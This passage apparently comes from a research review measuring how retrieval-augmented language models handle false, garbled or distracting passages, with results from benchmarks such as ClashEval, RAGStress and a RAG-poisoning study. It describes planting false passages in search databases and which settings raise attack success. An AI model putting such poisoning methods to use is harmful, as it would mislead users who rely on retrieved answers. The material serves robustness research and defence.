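*confidence inflation = average score of wrong answers with false passages − average score of wrong answers with clean passages*

With one false passage, the average score of GPT-4o's wrong answers was 1.17 higher than with clean passages, and with three it was 1.61 higher. For Llama, the increases were 0.87 and 1.59. These are large increases on a scale from 0 to 2. Because no average can exceed 2, each model's wrong answers with clean passages must have averaged 0.41 or less, so at least 59% of them had the lowest score. Many of the clean-passage "overrides" were therefore hedged replies.

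False passages thus changed the kind of error more than the number of errors. GPT-4o's wrong answers increased by half, from 28 to 42, and went from mostly hedged to mostly assertive. The change in wording may matter more to someone reading the answers. However, the scores depend on one researcher's judgement of tone, and Yigit-Sert reports no check by a second reader.

The LightRAG thesis measured tone automatically, counting words such as "must" and "shall", and found little change. In a run with planted passages for about half the questions, accuracy among answered questions fell from 90% to 68%, while the share of strongly worded answers fell only from 63% to 59%. The two results are compatible because LightRAG gave definite answers from the start, so its wording had little room to become more assertive. In both systems, a confident tone was almost no guide to whether the evidence was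 sound.

### Searching deeper and copying the falsehood

In a deployed system, the number of false passages depends on how many passages the search returns and how many copies of the falsehood the collection holds. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) varied both numbers, using 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO, a dataset of Bing queries. They ran 432 combinations of settings and used regression to estimate each setting's average effect.

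Some of their systems searched a second database containing the same documents. The researchers planted false passages in one database or in both.

| Change | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second, clean database | −4.4 points | +6.0 points |
| Plant false passages in the second database too | +6.2 points | −6.6 points |
| Both changes together | +1.8 points | −0.6 points |

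In the last row, which is the sum of the other two, doubling both the false and the true passages leaves attack success and accuracy almost unchanged. This suggests that the ratio of false to true passages matters more than their number.

Search depth worked in a similar way. Returning five passages instead of two raised the chance that a planted passage was among them by 9.2 percentage points. Search depth isn't among the five largest effects on attack success, so its average effect there was smaller than 4.4 points. Deeper searches also find more true passages, which may offset some of the harm. The effect varied by search method, and deeper search often raised attack success when the system relied on word matching. The choice of answering model mattered more than any of these settings. GPT-OSS-120B gave the planted answer 16.9 points more often than Llama 4 Scout.

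The tests described so far all used falsehoods written or edited for the experiment. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead used text that people had posted on Reddit for their own reasons. Its dataset, RAGuard, pairs 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates with 16,331 Reddit documents. The model judges each claim true or false, and the fact-checking organization PolitiFact supplies the correct verdict. The table shows accuracy for four of the eight models tested.

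| Model | No documents | 1 retrieved | 5 retrieved | Misleading documents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 36.8% |

All eight models did worse with retrieved documents than without them, even though the prompt warned that the documents might be wrong or irrelevant. When given only misleading documents, every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

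The last column overstates the effect of an average misleading post. A document counted as misleading if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict after reading it, so the set was selected for especially harmful documents. The result is still not circular for the other models, several of which did worse than GPT-4o.

The middle columns are closer to ordinary use. Retrieving five documents instead of one raised the share of claims with a misleading document in the results from 21% to 45%. Accuracy fell for four models and rose for the other four. The added exposure had no consistent effect, probably because the longer list also brought in supporting documents. Nearly three-quarters of the collection is neither misleading nor supporting, so distraction by these documents may explain part of the accuracy loss when only one document is retrieved.

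### Comparing the curves

The studies measure different things, so their error rates aren't directly comparable. We can still compare how much of each study's rise in errors comes with the first false evidence added, and how much comes as more is added.

| Test | First dose | Harm at the first dose | Further harm at the highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, Llama 3.1 8B, English claims | 40% of affected sentences | 58 points of accuracy | 5 points |
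| LightRAG thesis, building rules | 1 planted passage | at least 24 points more true values missing | 24 points |
| Yigit-Sert, GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 1 of 3 passages | 4 points of override rate | 15 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, SQuAD | about 0.6 of 5 passages | 4 points of attack success | 87 points |

The amount of true evidence left after the first dose explains much of this pattern. Shah's edits changed the sentences that mattered, so little true evidence was left to contradict them. In the last two rows, most of the prompt was still true at the first dose, and the largest losses came when few or no true passages remained. The older models in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* showed the same tendency.

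The LightRAG result is an exception because one planted passage did substantial damage even alongside several genuine references. One possible reason is that few models will have memorized the required width of an escape stair. Yigit-Sert's override rate covers only questions that the model could answer from memory, so its memory also supported the correct answer. If this explanation is right, a company using RAG on private documents should expect a curve more like LightRAG's, with substantial harm from the first false passage.

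When no passage supports the true answer, models rarely produce it from memory. When three small models in Setiawan's study answered from misleading passages instead of declining, they gave the planted answer 59.6% of the time, another wrong answer 36.2% and the correct answer 4.3%. Even a minority of true passages may help. In Lee and Kim's forced-exposure test, three models received two true passages and six false ones, and each still correctly answered more than a fifth of the questions it had got right with clean passages. Those models were stronger than Setiawan's, which may explain part of the difference.

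The share of passages that are false isn't enough to predict the error rate, because it doesn't distinguish clean passages that contradict the falsehood from irrelevant ones. *RAGStress* tags every stored document as clean or corrupted, which lets an experimenter control the mixture, but a test also needs to record which clean passages state the answer.

Su and colleagues independently varied the number of false passages and the number of passages stating the true answer, from zero to five each, on Natural Questions. Scores fell as false passages were added and recovered as true ones were added. Their multiple-choice format rules out drift, so the results can't show how often a model would invent a third answer when its passages disagree. The "neither" column in RAG Security Bench suggests that this could be common when the evidence is evenly split. Repeating the experiment with free-text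 answers, and counting abstentions and drift separately, would show how often it happens on both datasets.

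## Error rates as the false statement becomes more extreme

The last moonwalk was in 1972. Changing that date to 1976 or to 1872 corrupts a passage by the same amount, but 1872 is the more severe error because it is wrong by a century rather than four years. A sensible reader would be quicker to reject 1872, since no one had flown an aeroplane by then.

Two benchmarks deliberately vary how extreme the false statement is, and their results seem to conflict. In the first, from 2024, models became less likely to follow a passage as its falsehood grew more extreme. In the second, from October 2026, an obvious falsehood usually did about as much harm as a subtle one, and with one kind of corruption the middle level did the most harm. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the benchmarks altered.

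### ClashEval: from slightly wrong to absurd

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, had GPT-4o write almost 1,300 questions from web pages in six domains: drug doses, Olympic records, news, and the dates, names and places in Wikipedia articles. They then altered the answer in each page by several degrees:

- They multiplied doses, records and figures in the news by ten factors, from 0.1 to 10.
- They shifted years by as much as a century in either direction.
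- They gave each name and place a slight, a significant and a comical replacement. "Bob Green", for instance, became "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" and "Blob Lawnface".

Six models answered each question without the page and then with it. The table covers cases where the model's answer without the page was right and the page was wrong. It pools all degrees of alteration.

| Model (2024 versions) | Kept the true answer | Gave the page's false answer | Neither |
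|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% |

To see how severity affects these choices, Wu and colleagues calculated a context preference rate:

*context preference rate = answers that match the page / all answers*

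The adoption rate is how often a model follows a false page. In a straight-line fit, this rate fell as the size of the alteration increased. For alterations of the same size, Claude Opus followed the page about 30% less often than GPT-4o.

One example concerns olanzapine, a psychiatric drug. The original page listed 30 mg as the maximum daily dose for agitation, and GPT-4o's closed-book answer was 20 mg. GPT-4o still answered 20 mg when the page's figure was changed to 3, 12 or 300 mg, but it answered 45 mg when the figure was changed to 45 mg. It therefore rejected an overdose ten times the true maximum but repeated one 50% above it, which a nurse would be less likely to notice.

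Distance from the answer key is not always a good measure of how believable a number is. Another example asks for the Olympic record in the men's 10,000 metres in speed skating and gives 49.45 seconds as the correct answer, which would take an average speed of over 700 kilometres per hour. The most extreme alteration, just over eight minutes, is much closer to an achievable time, and GPT-4o accepted it. The paper also defines distance inconsistently. Its text describes the gap between the page and the model's closed-book answer, while the caption to the graphs describes the gap between the page and the reference answer. The two answers differ whenever the closed-book one is wrong, and GPT-4o got only 47% of the questions right closed-book.

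A pooled score on this benchmark also depends heavily on the share of passages that are altered. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B and 10,942 ClashEval records, 89% of which had altered passages. A method that never reads the passage scored highest in that comparison by abstaining. In a collection where most documents are true, abstaining in the same way would lose most of the benefit of retrieval.

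### The second slope: how sure the model was

Wu and colleagues also found that models followed the passage less often when they were more confident in their own answer. They measured confidence as the average probability a model assigned to the tokens of its closed-book answer. The slope of the context preference rate against this probability ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the domain. At −0.45, the context preference rate is 4.5 percentage points lower when the probability is 10 points higher. They could measure confidence only for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, because token probabilities were not available for the other models.

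The wording of the prompt also changed this slope. GPT-4 had lower preference rates and a steeper fall when prompted to use "reasonable judgment" than when prompted to adhere strictly to the passage.

The confidence slope does not appear in every test of newer models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as who directed a given film, and used the subject's Wikipedia page views to estimate how well a model knew the fact. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 97% to 100% of the time, whether the fact was obscure or famous. A slope appeared only when the model had already stated its own answer in an earlier turn. GPT-5.5 then switched to the falsehood on 94.6% of the obscure facts and 71.0% of the famous ones. An ordinary RAG prompt doesn't include that earlier turn, so a model's confidence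 may not keep it from repeating falsehoods about famous facts.

### Other tests of unbelievable claims

Newer models are still misled less often when the false statement is absurd, at least under some instructions. *Task Matters* compares believable with unbelievable contradictions. One question asks what made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model's own answer is a boulder, a passage attributing the grooves to the pull of Mars's gravity is a believable contradiction, and one attributing them to a dance party is an unbelievable one. With a prompt to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was 89.2% accurate when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it believably, and 71.8% when the contradiction was unbelievable.

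That 38-point difference is in the same direction as the first ClashEval slope. But the believable passages came from existing datasets, while GPT-4o rewrote passages to make the unbelievable ones, so differences in style could account for part of the gap.

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested invented claims at four levels of plausibility in groups of six AI agents. One agent promoted a claim through messages and web articles, and the other five decided whether to accept it. Averaged over four Qwen3 models, acceptance was 97.8% for highly plausible claims, 96.0% for moderately plausible ones, 83.9% for implausible ones and 82.4% for impossible ones. Most of the decline came between "moderately plausible" and "implausible". The claims concerned things that don't exist, so the agents had no remembered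 answer to compare them with. This makes the experiment a poor guide to acceptance rates in question answering, but it does show that most agents can accept a claim even when it is impossible.

Small numerical errors are harder to detect than large ones, even for a model whose task is to check them. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) sorts altered figures in a fact-checking test by how far they are from the original. The base model judged 88.0% of cases correctly when the figure was off by up to 10%, and 94.1% when it was off by 25% to 50%.

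### RAGStress: four kinds of corruption at three severities

Yang, Ma and Du, of Amazon, released *RAGStress* in October 2026. They turned each of the 14,042 test questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, into a short reference article. Each clean article gives the letter and text of the correct option, then lists all four options. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, wrote twelve corrupted versions of every article, one for each combination of four corruption types and three severities.

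| Type | What changes | What severity controls | Does the article still name the right option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual corruption | A wrong option replaces the correct answer | How believable the wrong option is | No |
| Contradiction | An added statement says another option is correct | How boldly the statement is worded | Yes, alongside the wrong one |
| Numeric typo | A number in the correct answer loses, gains or swaps digits | Size of the error | Yes, by its letter |
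| Irrelevant filler | Two or three sentences on another subject follow the article | Distance from the subject | Yes |

Five models each answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions, for a total of 52,500 answers. The conditions were closed-book, clean articles only, each of the twelve corrupted sets, and all the articles mixed together. The prompt included no warning that articles might be wrong.

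The search returned five articles, and a filter limited it to one set at a time. Each set has only one article per MMLU question, so the other four must have been written for other questions. So under factual corruption, the prompt usually contains one false article on the question and nothing that contradicts it.

The table gives accuracy, averaged over the three severities where there are any.

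| Model | Closed-book | Clean | Factual corruption | Contradiction | Numeric typo | Filler | All mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 89.2% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 51.0% | 92.2% | 98.2% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 65.0% | 95.2% | 98.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 42.1% | 92.5% | 99.0% | 81.6% |
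| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 31.7% | 88.6% | 94.0% | 74.7% |

Clean accuracy is close to 100% for every model because the clean article includes the letter of the answer. The drop in accuracy under corruption is therefore almost the same as the fooled rate. Factual corruption lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points for Opus 4.6 and by as much as 71 for Llama 3.1 8B, with the other models in between. Filler lowers average accuracy by less than 5 points for every model.

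The kind of corruption mattered far more than its severity. Factual corruption left accuracy 25 to 69 points lower than filler did. Each model's accuracy varied by at most 3 points across the subtle, moderate and obvious versions of factual corruption, a difference within the margin of error.

The design produces part of this contrast. An article with a typo or some filler still names the right option, so a model can copy the letter and ignore everything else. These conditions show that models cope with clutter around an answer, but they give little evidence about what happens when the answer is missing.

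Shah's fact-checking test doesn't have this problem, and the kind of corruption mattered there too. On German claims at the 40% level, Llama 3.1 8B was 49% accurate after random deletions and 31% accurate after misleading edits.

### The dip at moderate contradictions

Severity did matter for contradictions, though not in the expected order.

| Model | Subtle | Moderate | Obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
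| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 88.4% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.7% | 41.1% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 67.1% | 59.7% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.9% | 35.7% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0% | 23.1% | 33.9% |

Four of the five models did markedly worse at the moderate level than at either of the other levels, while Claude Opus 4.6 barely varied. Yang, Ma and Du are confident of the dip for Claude Sonnet 4 but caution that some of the other gaps might be due to chance. However, their published figures make sampling error an unlikely explanation for the pattern. Among the four models that dipped, DeepSeek R1 has the smallest gap between moderate and obvious, at 8.4 points. If we treat the two conditions as separate samples of 700 questions, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about 3 to 13 points.

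The cause of this pattern is less clear, but wording may explain part of it. The added statement is hedged in the subtle versions and stated flatly in the obvious ones. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such wording directly in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They expressed 3,462 false facts in 19 ways each and tested 18 models with up to 30 billion parameters. Statements that used "might" or reported somebody's belief persuaded models less than average, while appeals to authority and a formal tone persuaded them more. These results fit the first half of the pattern, where harm grows as the hedging disappears.

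It doesn't explain why the boldest statements did less harm than the moderate ones. Du and colleagues did not find that words like "definitely" made a claim less persuasive. A blunt contradiction may be easier to spot as an error when the article has just given a different answer, but nobody has tested this.

The dip may also come from how the articles were made. Each severity level is an instruction to Claude 3 Haiku, and no person checked whether the resulting texts differ in severity as intended. For example, Haiku may have responded to the "moderate" instruction with statements that read like an official correction. Having a second model write the same twelve versions would show whether the dip comes from the models being tested or from one prompt.

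### A good memory is not the same as resistance

Qwen3-32B had higher closed-book accuracy than Claude Opus 4.6 (83.1% against 78.6%), but under factual corruption it scored 29.9% and Opus scored 74.7%. Among these five models, closed-book accuracy predicted robustness poorly.

The ranking of the models depends on the baseline. Llama 3.1 8B lost the most accuracy compared with clean articles, but it had gained most of that accuracy from the articles. The next table instead compares accuracy under factual corruption with closed-book accuracy, which shows how much worse off a user is than without retrieval.

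| Model | Loss against clean articles | Loss against closed-book |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 points | 4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 points | 35 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 points | 27 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 70 points | 53 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 points | 15 points |

By the second measure, the false article hurt Qwen3-32B's results the most, while Opus 4.6 did nearly as well as it did without the article. Both Claude models read text that another Claude model had corrupted, which might have helped them recognize it. That can't fully explain Opus's result, because Sonnet 4 did about as badly as DeepSeek R1. The models also ran through different interfaces, and MMLU questions have probably appeared in their training data, both of which could shift the closed-book scores.

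Multiple choice limits what we can learn about the errors. The scoring program takes the first option letter in the reply, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the planted answer from the other two wrong options. The scoring also has no category for abstention. Drift was common in Setiawan's free-text test, but *RAGStress* can't show whether a more obvious falsehood would change the share of drift or make models decline to answer more often.

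### Why the mixed collection looks safer than it is

In the mixed condition, the search covered all thirteen versions of every article. Corrupted versions made up about 79% of the results, yet accuracy was between 75% and 95%. Qwen3-32B scored 81.6%, compared with 29.9% when it was given only passages with factual corruption. Someone who tested only the mixed condition could conclude that these systems tolerate a largely corrupted collection.

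The 79% figure is misleading, because most of the corrupted articles still name the right option. Only the three versions with factual corruption remove it, and the other ten support the right answer at least in part. As with the number of false passages, accuracy depends on how much of the text the model receives supports the right answer. Even so, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B scored slightly lower with the mixed collection than with no retrieval.

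### Two benchmarks, different meanings of severity

The downward slope in ClashEval and the flat or U-shaped results in *RAGStress* come from altering different things.

| Test | What "more extreme" means | Most extreme case | Effect on false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Further from the truth, or sillier | Ten times the dose; "Blob Lawnface" | Fewer |
| *Task Matters*, own knowledge only | Harder to believe | A dance party on Phobos | Fewer |
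| *RAGStress*, factual corruption | A weaker wrong option | Still one of the exam's own options | Almost none |
| *RAGStress*, contradiction | A bolder statement | A flat assertion | Most errors at the middle level |

If an exam asked when people last walked on the Moon and offered 1969, 1972, 1975 and 1979, an "obvious" factual corruption could only name the least believable of the three wrong years. Even the least believable option is usually plausible, because exam writers choose wrong options that will tempt students. ClashEval's scale, by contrast, would extend to 1872, a century before the correct year.

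Both results are consistent with models following almost any believable falsehood and starting to resist only when a statement becomes hard to believe. Within the believable range, extra distance from the truth would make little difference, as with factual corruption in *RAGStress*. On a benchmark that runs from believable to absurd statements, the error rate would fall, and fitting a straight line to the results would make a sudden drop look steady. The results of Yu and colleagues also fit this explanation, since they show one large step between plausible and implausible claims. It remains a conjecture because no experiment has tested both ranges on the same questions.

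SQuAD would suit an experiment that varies how extreme the false statement is, because many of its answers are dates and numbers. An experimenter could shift the same year in a passage by 1, 4, 20 and 100 years, leave the rest of the passage unchanged, and ask people how believable each version is. If the model answers in free text, the experimenter could see whether it responds to an absurd date by giving the true date, abstaining, or inventing a third date.

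## Error rates when passages are garbled, irrelevant or silent on the answer

Most of the corruption described so far gives the model a false statement, but a passage can also fail because the answer is garbled or missing. A bad scan might turn "December 1972" into "Dec#mb r 1?7", or a search for the date of the last moonwalk might return a true passage about the Apollo 17 spacecraft that gives no date. The model can then recover the answer from what is left, answer from memory, abstain or invent something.

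### Scrambling the letters of a SQuAD passage

Bradley adapted NeoSQuAD, his multiple-choice version of SQuAD, to test how much a passage can be corrupted before a model can no longer answer questions about it. A program replaces each byte of the passage (one character in plain English text) with probability *p*, drawing the new byte at random from all 256 possible values. The question and the three answer options stay intact. Bradley ran the test at eight values of *p* from 0 to 0.9.

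The damage grows faster than *p*, because one bad character can spoil a whole word. The chance that a four-digit year survives intact is about *(1 − p)⁴*, which is 41% at *p* = 0.2, 13% at 0.4 and 3% at 0.6. But a model doesn't need the whole year to pick 1972 from a list that also offers 1969 and 1975, because a fragment such as "1#72" is enough.

In Bradley's first trials, the best model chose the right option about 65% of the time when every byte of the passage was random. Such a score is weak evidence that a model can read the passage, so he scored models only on the contextual core, the 1,027 questions that two models had both missed without the passage.

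On those questions, the twelve models he tested had similar scores when the text was clean, but the scores had spread out by *p* = 0.3. By 0.6, all except o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro had fallen below the one-third expected from guessing. Both of these models reason at length before answering, but that alone doesn't explain their lead, because o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also do this and scored no better than ordinary models.

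Scores fell below chance because of how Bradley chose the questions. Each question had a wrong option that two models had already chosen, and most of the other models evidently chose the same ones. Guesses made without evidence were therefore far from random, and two models may agree on an answer only because they share a bias.

NeoSQuAD can't show whether these models would have abstained, because the prompt required an answer. The newest model dates from March 2025, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

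### When the answer survives but the words around it don't

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on SQuAD, school science questions and common-sense questions. They damaged words instead of bytes and used free-text answers for SQuAD. The table shows how their four kinds of damage changed a sentence from one of the science questions, "George wants to warm his hands quickly by rubbing them."

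| Damage | What the program does | Result at a 50% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes words | "George wants to hands rubbing." |
| Replacement | Swaps words for "the", "of", "and" and the like | "an wants to warm or a the by rubbing them." |
| Spelling | Shuffles the inner letters of words | "George wnats to wram his hndas quickly by rubbing tehm." |
| Added sentences | Inserts unrelated statements | "Dolphins jump water. Monkeys climb." follows the sentence |

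Deletion and replacement lowered accuracy most, misspelling lowered it less, and added sentences lowered it least. The added sentences had much the same effect as the irrelevant filler in *RAGStress*. Accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased.

Corruption affected SQuAD the most of the three tasks, probably in part because of the test design. The program damaged both the passage and the question in SQuAD, but it left the answer options intact in the other two tasks, which are multiple-choice. A model could therefore often pick the sensible option in those tasks even when half the question was missing.

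Garg and Beck call a prompt "repaired" when the model gives the right answer despite the damage. In most of their analyses of language models, an answer counts as right if its word-overlap F1 is at least 0.5. This threshold is lenient because it would accept "December 1976" when the correct answer is "December 1972". The model may also produce the right answer from memory rather than from the damaged text.

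The program is supposed to leave the answer untouched, but it seems to have changed it in one of the paper's examples. A SQuAD passage reports that 84% of Egyptians in a poll supported one punishment, 77% a second and 82% a third. The question asks about the first. In the version with replaced words, "84%" has become "and%", while 77% and 82% remain as plausible wrong answers. If this is not a misprint, some of the harm attributed to replacing words comes from losing the answer.

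To study recovery without world knowledge, Garg and Beck also trained small models from scratch on undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. When zeros replaced 10% of the numbers in a sequence, the larger model still predicted the next number correctly 95% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 67% with 30% replaced and 23% with half replaced. The model can tolerate some replaced numbers because the intact ones still show the rule. A passage has similar redundancy when it gives a date three times rather than once.

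The researchers then tested whether they could detect damaged prompts from the language models' internal activity. A simple classifier reading that activity told damaged prompts from clean ones almost perfectly, but predicting which damaged prompts would lead to a wrong answer was harder. Using activity from the first layer, the classifier ranked a random failure above a random success 78% of the time, where chance is 50%. Evidently, a model's internal activity can indicate that a text is damaged even when the model answers wrongly.

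### Why a passage close to the topic misleads more than a random one

A search step rarely returns scrambled text. Its usual failure is a readable, true passage that doesn't answer the question. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly such a passage tempts a model to answer anyway. They gave the model a question and one passage without the answer, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain one. The distracting effect is

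*DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)*

A value near 1 means the model will almost certainly answer. Some of those answers may be correct from memory, so the researchers use the measure mainly to compare passages for the same question.

They then gave the models Natural Questions items with the passage that contains the answer and one distractor. A weak distractor has an effect below 0.2 and a hard one above 0.8. For four of the seven models, the table shows accuracy with the answer passage alone and how many percentage points it fell with each kind of distractor.

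| Model | Accuracy, answer passage only | Loss from a weak distractor | Loss from a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 3.2 points | 11.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 0.5 points | 6.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 1.0 points | 5.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 2.0 points | 8.7 points |

Across all seven models, a hard distractor cost 6 to 11 percentage points, although the passage with the answer was in every prompt.

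Better search returns more distracting passages. The higher an answerless passage ranked in the search results, the more it distracted the model, and adding a reranker raised the average distracting effect among the top five. Amiraz and colleagues argue that the same features that cause a search system to mistakenly rank such a passage highly can also mislead the model. Unlike a random passage, it may name the right person and contain the right sort of fact.

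The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write several kinds of passage that didn't contain the answer. Those that merely discussed a related topic distracted models least, and those that tentatively mentioned a wrong answer distracted them most. For example, one question was which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A generated passage described the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a misconception. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, gave that film as its answer even with the true passage in the prompt. The generated passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 on Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B.

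Part of the harm from distracting passages resembles the harm from planted falsehoods, since the passage contains a wrong answer even if no sentence presents it as the answer. In their Magic Mushroom benchmark, Zhang and colleagues give an example from Natural Questions in which the distracting passage is true. The question asks when Catholic churches were allowed back in England, and the answer key gives 1850. One passage notes that England remained Catholic until 1534, and the model answered "1534", copying a real date that belongs to a different event. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are similarly paired with passages that contain plausible wrong answers.

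### From ten good passages to none

Magic Mushroom also measures how answers change as bad passages replace good ones. The next table gives results on its Natural Questions items, with ten passages in each prompt. Each cell gives the average correctness score, which includes partial credit from a GPT-4 judge, followed by the abstention rate, both as percentages.

| Model | No passages | 0% bad | 50% bad | 90% bad | 100% bad |
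|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 / 14.8 | 84.1 / 2.4 | 73.9 / 2.7 | 44.9 / 4.7 | 18.0 / 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.8 / 7.2 | 81.9 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 5.4 | 58.8 / 8.3 | 28.9 / 16.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.3 / 65.6 | 72.7 / 13.8 | 62.9 / 18.3 | 27.5 / 37.9 | 7.4 / 45.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 41.2 / 34.7 | 84.3 / 9.3 | 79.8 / 8.8 | 52.2 / 25.4 | 14.2 / 45.3 |

All four models did worse with only bad passages than with no passages. With bad passages, the two smaller models also abstained less often, while the two larger ones abstained more. Both prompts instructed the models to decline if they lacked information, so the ten bad passages apparently made the smaller models more likely to answer.

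Zhang and colleagues also took the questions a model answered correctly without passages but not when all the passages were bad, and split them into wrong answers and abstentions. For Llama-3.1-8B, 23.4 points of correctness turned into wrong answers and 0.8 into abstentions. For DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, the figures were 14.7 and 28.8, so it lost more correct answers in total but replaced fewer of them with wrong ones.

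These figures don't show the effect of missing evidence alone, because about a third of the bad passages falsify the answer itself, and many of the "low quality" ones, nearly another quarter, contain other false details. With ten passages drawn at random from each question's pool of 31, more than 99% of the fully bad prompts would contain at least one falsified answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested each type of bad passage separately, using two small models. Without the passages that falsify the answer, correctness fell steeply at about 90% bad passages instead of 50%. One or two good passages among ten were then usually enough for a correct answer. Passages on unrelated subjects did the least harm.

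Ordinary search results are an even milder case. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 1,500 questions, a third of them from Natural Questions, and gave the models between 5 and 100 passages from a normal Wikipedia search. For every model, the answer with passages was at least as good as the closed-book answer in more than 80% of cases.

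That measure favors models that get few questions right closed-book, because a wrong answer can't get any worse when passages are added. The researchers give this as the reason Llama 3.1 70B scored below the 8B version. Mistral Large, a stronger closed-book model, did worse with passages than without them on about 14% of the questions. Adding passages usually raised average accuracy, even though it made some answers worse.

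### Questions about things the documents don't contain

None of these tests shows clearly how often a model makes something up, because a wrong answer may come from a distractor and a right one from memory. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, removed both possibilities. He filled a database with synthetic people, organizations and facts, then had a program write documents from it using templates. Some of his questions are about an entity that appears nowhere in the documents, and others are about a detail that a particular document leaves out.

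The fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model fails. A model can't remember facts about a person who doesn't exist, and the documents contain no planted answer to copy, so any specific reply about that person is invented. The rate therefore measures invention more directly than a test with planted falsehoods, where drift is the closest equivalent. The scoring also needs no model judge.

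Roig tested 35 open-weight models on documents totalling 32,000 tokens, roughly 24,000 words. Fewer models could handle the longer sets of 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. The rates below are each model's best across four temperature settings, and the medians in the last column come from his published figures.

| Length of documents | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Models below 10% | Median for the 11 models tested at every length |
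|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K tokens | 35 | 1.2% (GLM 4.5) | 7 | 23% |
| 128K tokens | 26 | 3.2% (GLM 4.5) | 5 | 22% |
| 200K tokens | 11 | 10.3% (Qwen3 Next 80B) | 0 | 41% |

The lowest rates exaggerate the effect of length, because Roig didn't test GLM 4.5 at 200K. Qwen3 Next's rate rose only from 7.0% at 32K to 10.3% at 200K. The last column is a fairer comparison, since it follows the same models at every length. Their median barely changed from 32K to 128K, then nearly doubled at 200K. The effect of length varied widely between models. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% at 32K to 14% at 128K and 70% at 200K, while the small Qwen3 4B had almost the same rate at 200K as at 32K.

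A model that is good at finding facts may still invent them. With a context length of 32K tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of questions whose answer was in a single document, and GLM 4.5 Air answered 91%. When asked about information that wasn't in the documents, Llama made up an answer 50% of the time and GLM 4.5 Air 3%. The two models would score about equally on a test in which every question can be answered from the passage, such as the original SQuAD.

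Llama 3.1 8B fabricated answers to 40% of these questions at 32K, but a compressed version of the same model abstained every time in Fasolino's irrelevant-passage control. The prompts differed, and Roig's collections, unlike Fasolino's passages, were full of records that could resemble the missing one. The difference in results fits the finding of Amiraz and colleagues that models decline more readily when nothing in the text looks like an answer.

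Roig's experiment varies the length of the documents but keeps them accurate, so it doesn't measure the effect of corruption. The results cover only open-weight models available in late 2025 and can't be taken as error rates for the best current systems.

### Copied errors and invented ones

A planted falsehood supplies the wrong answer. As more passages contain the falsehood and fewer contain the truth, wrong answers should become more common and cluster on the planted value. Readers can trace the error by checking the passages.

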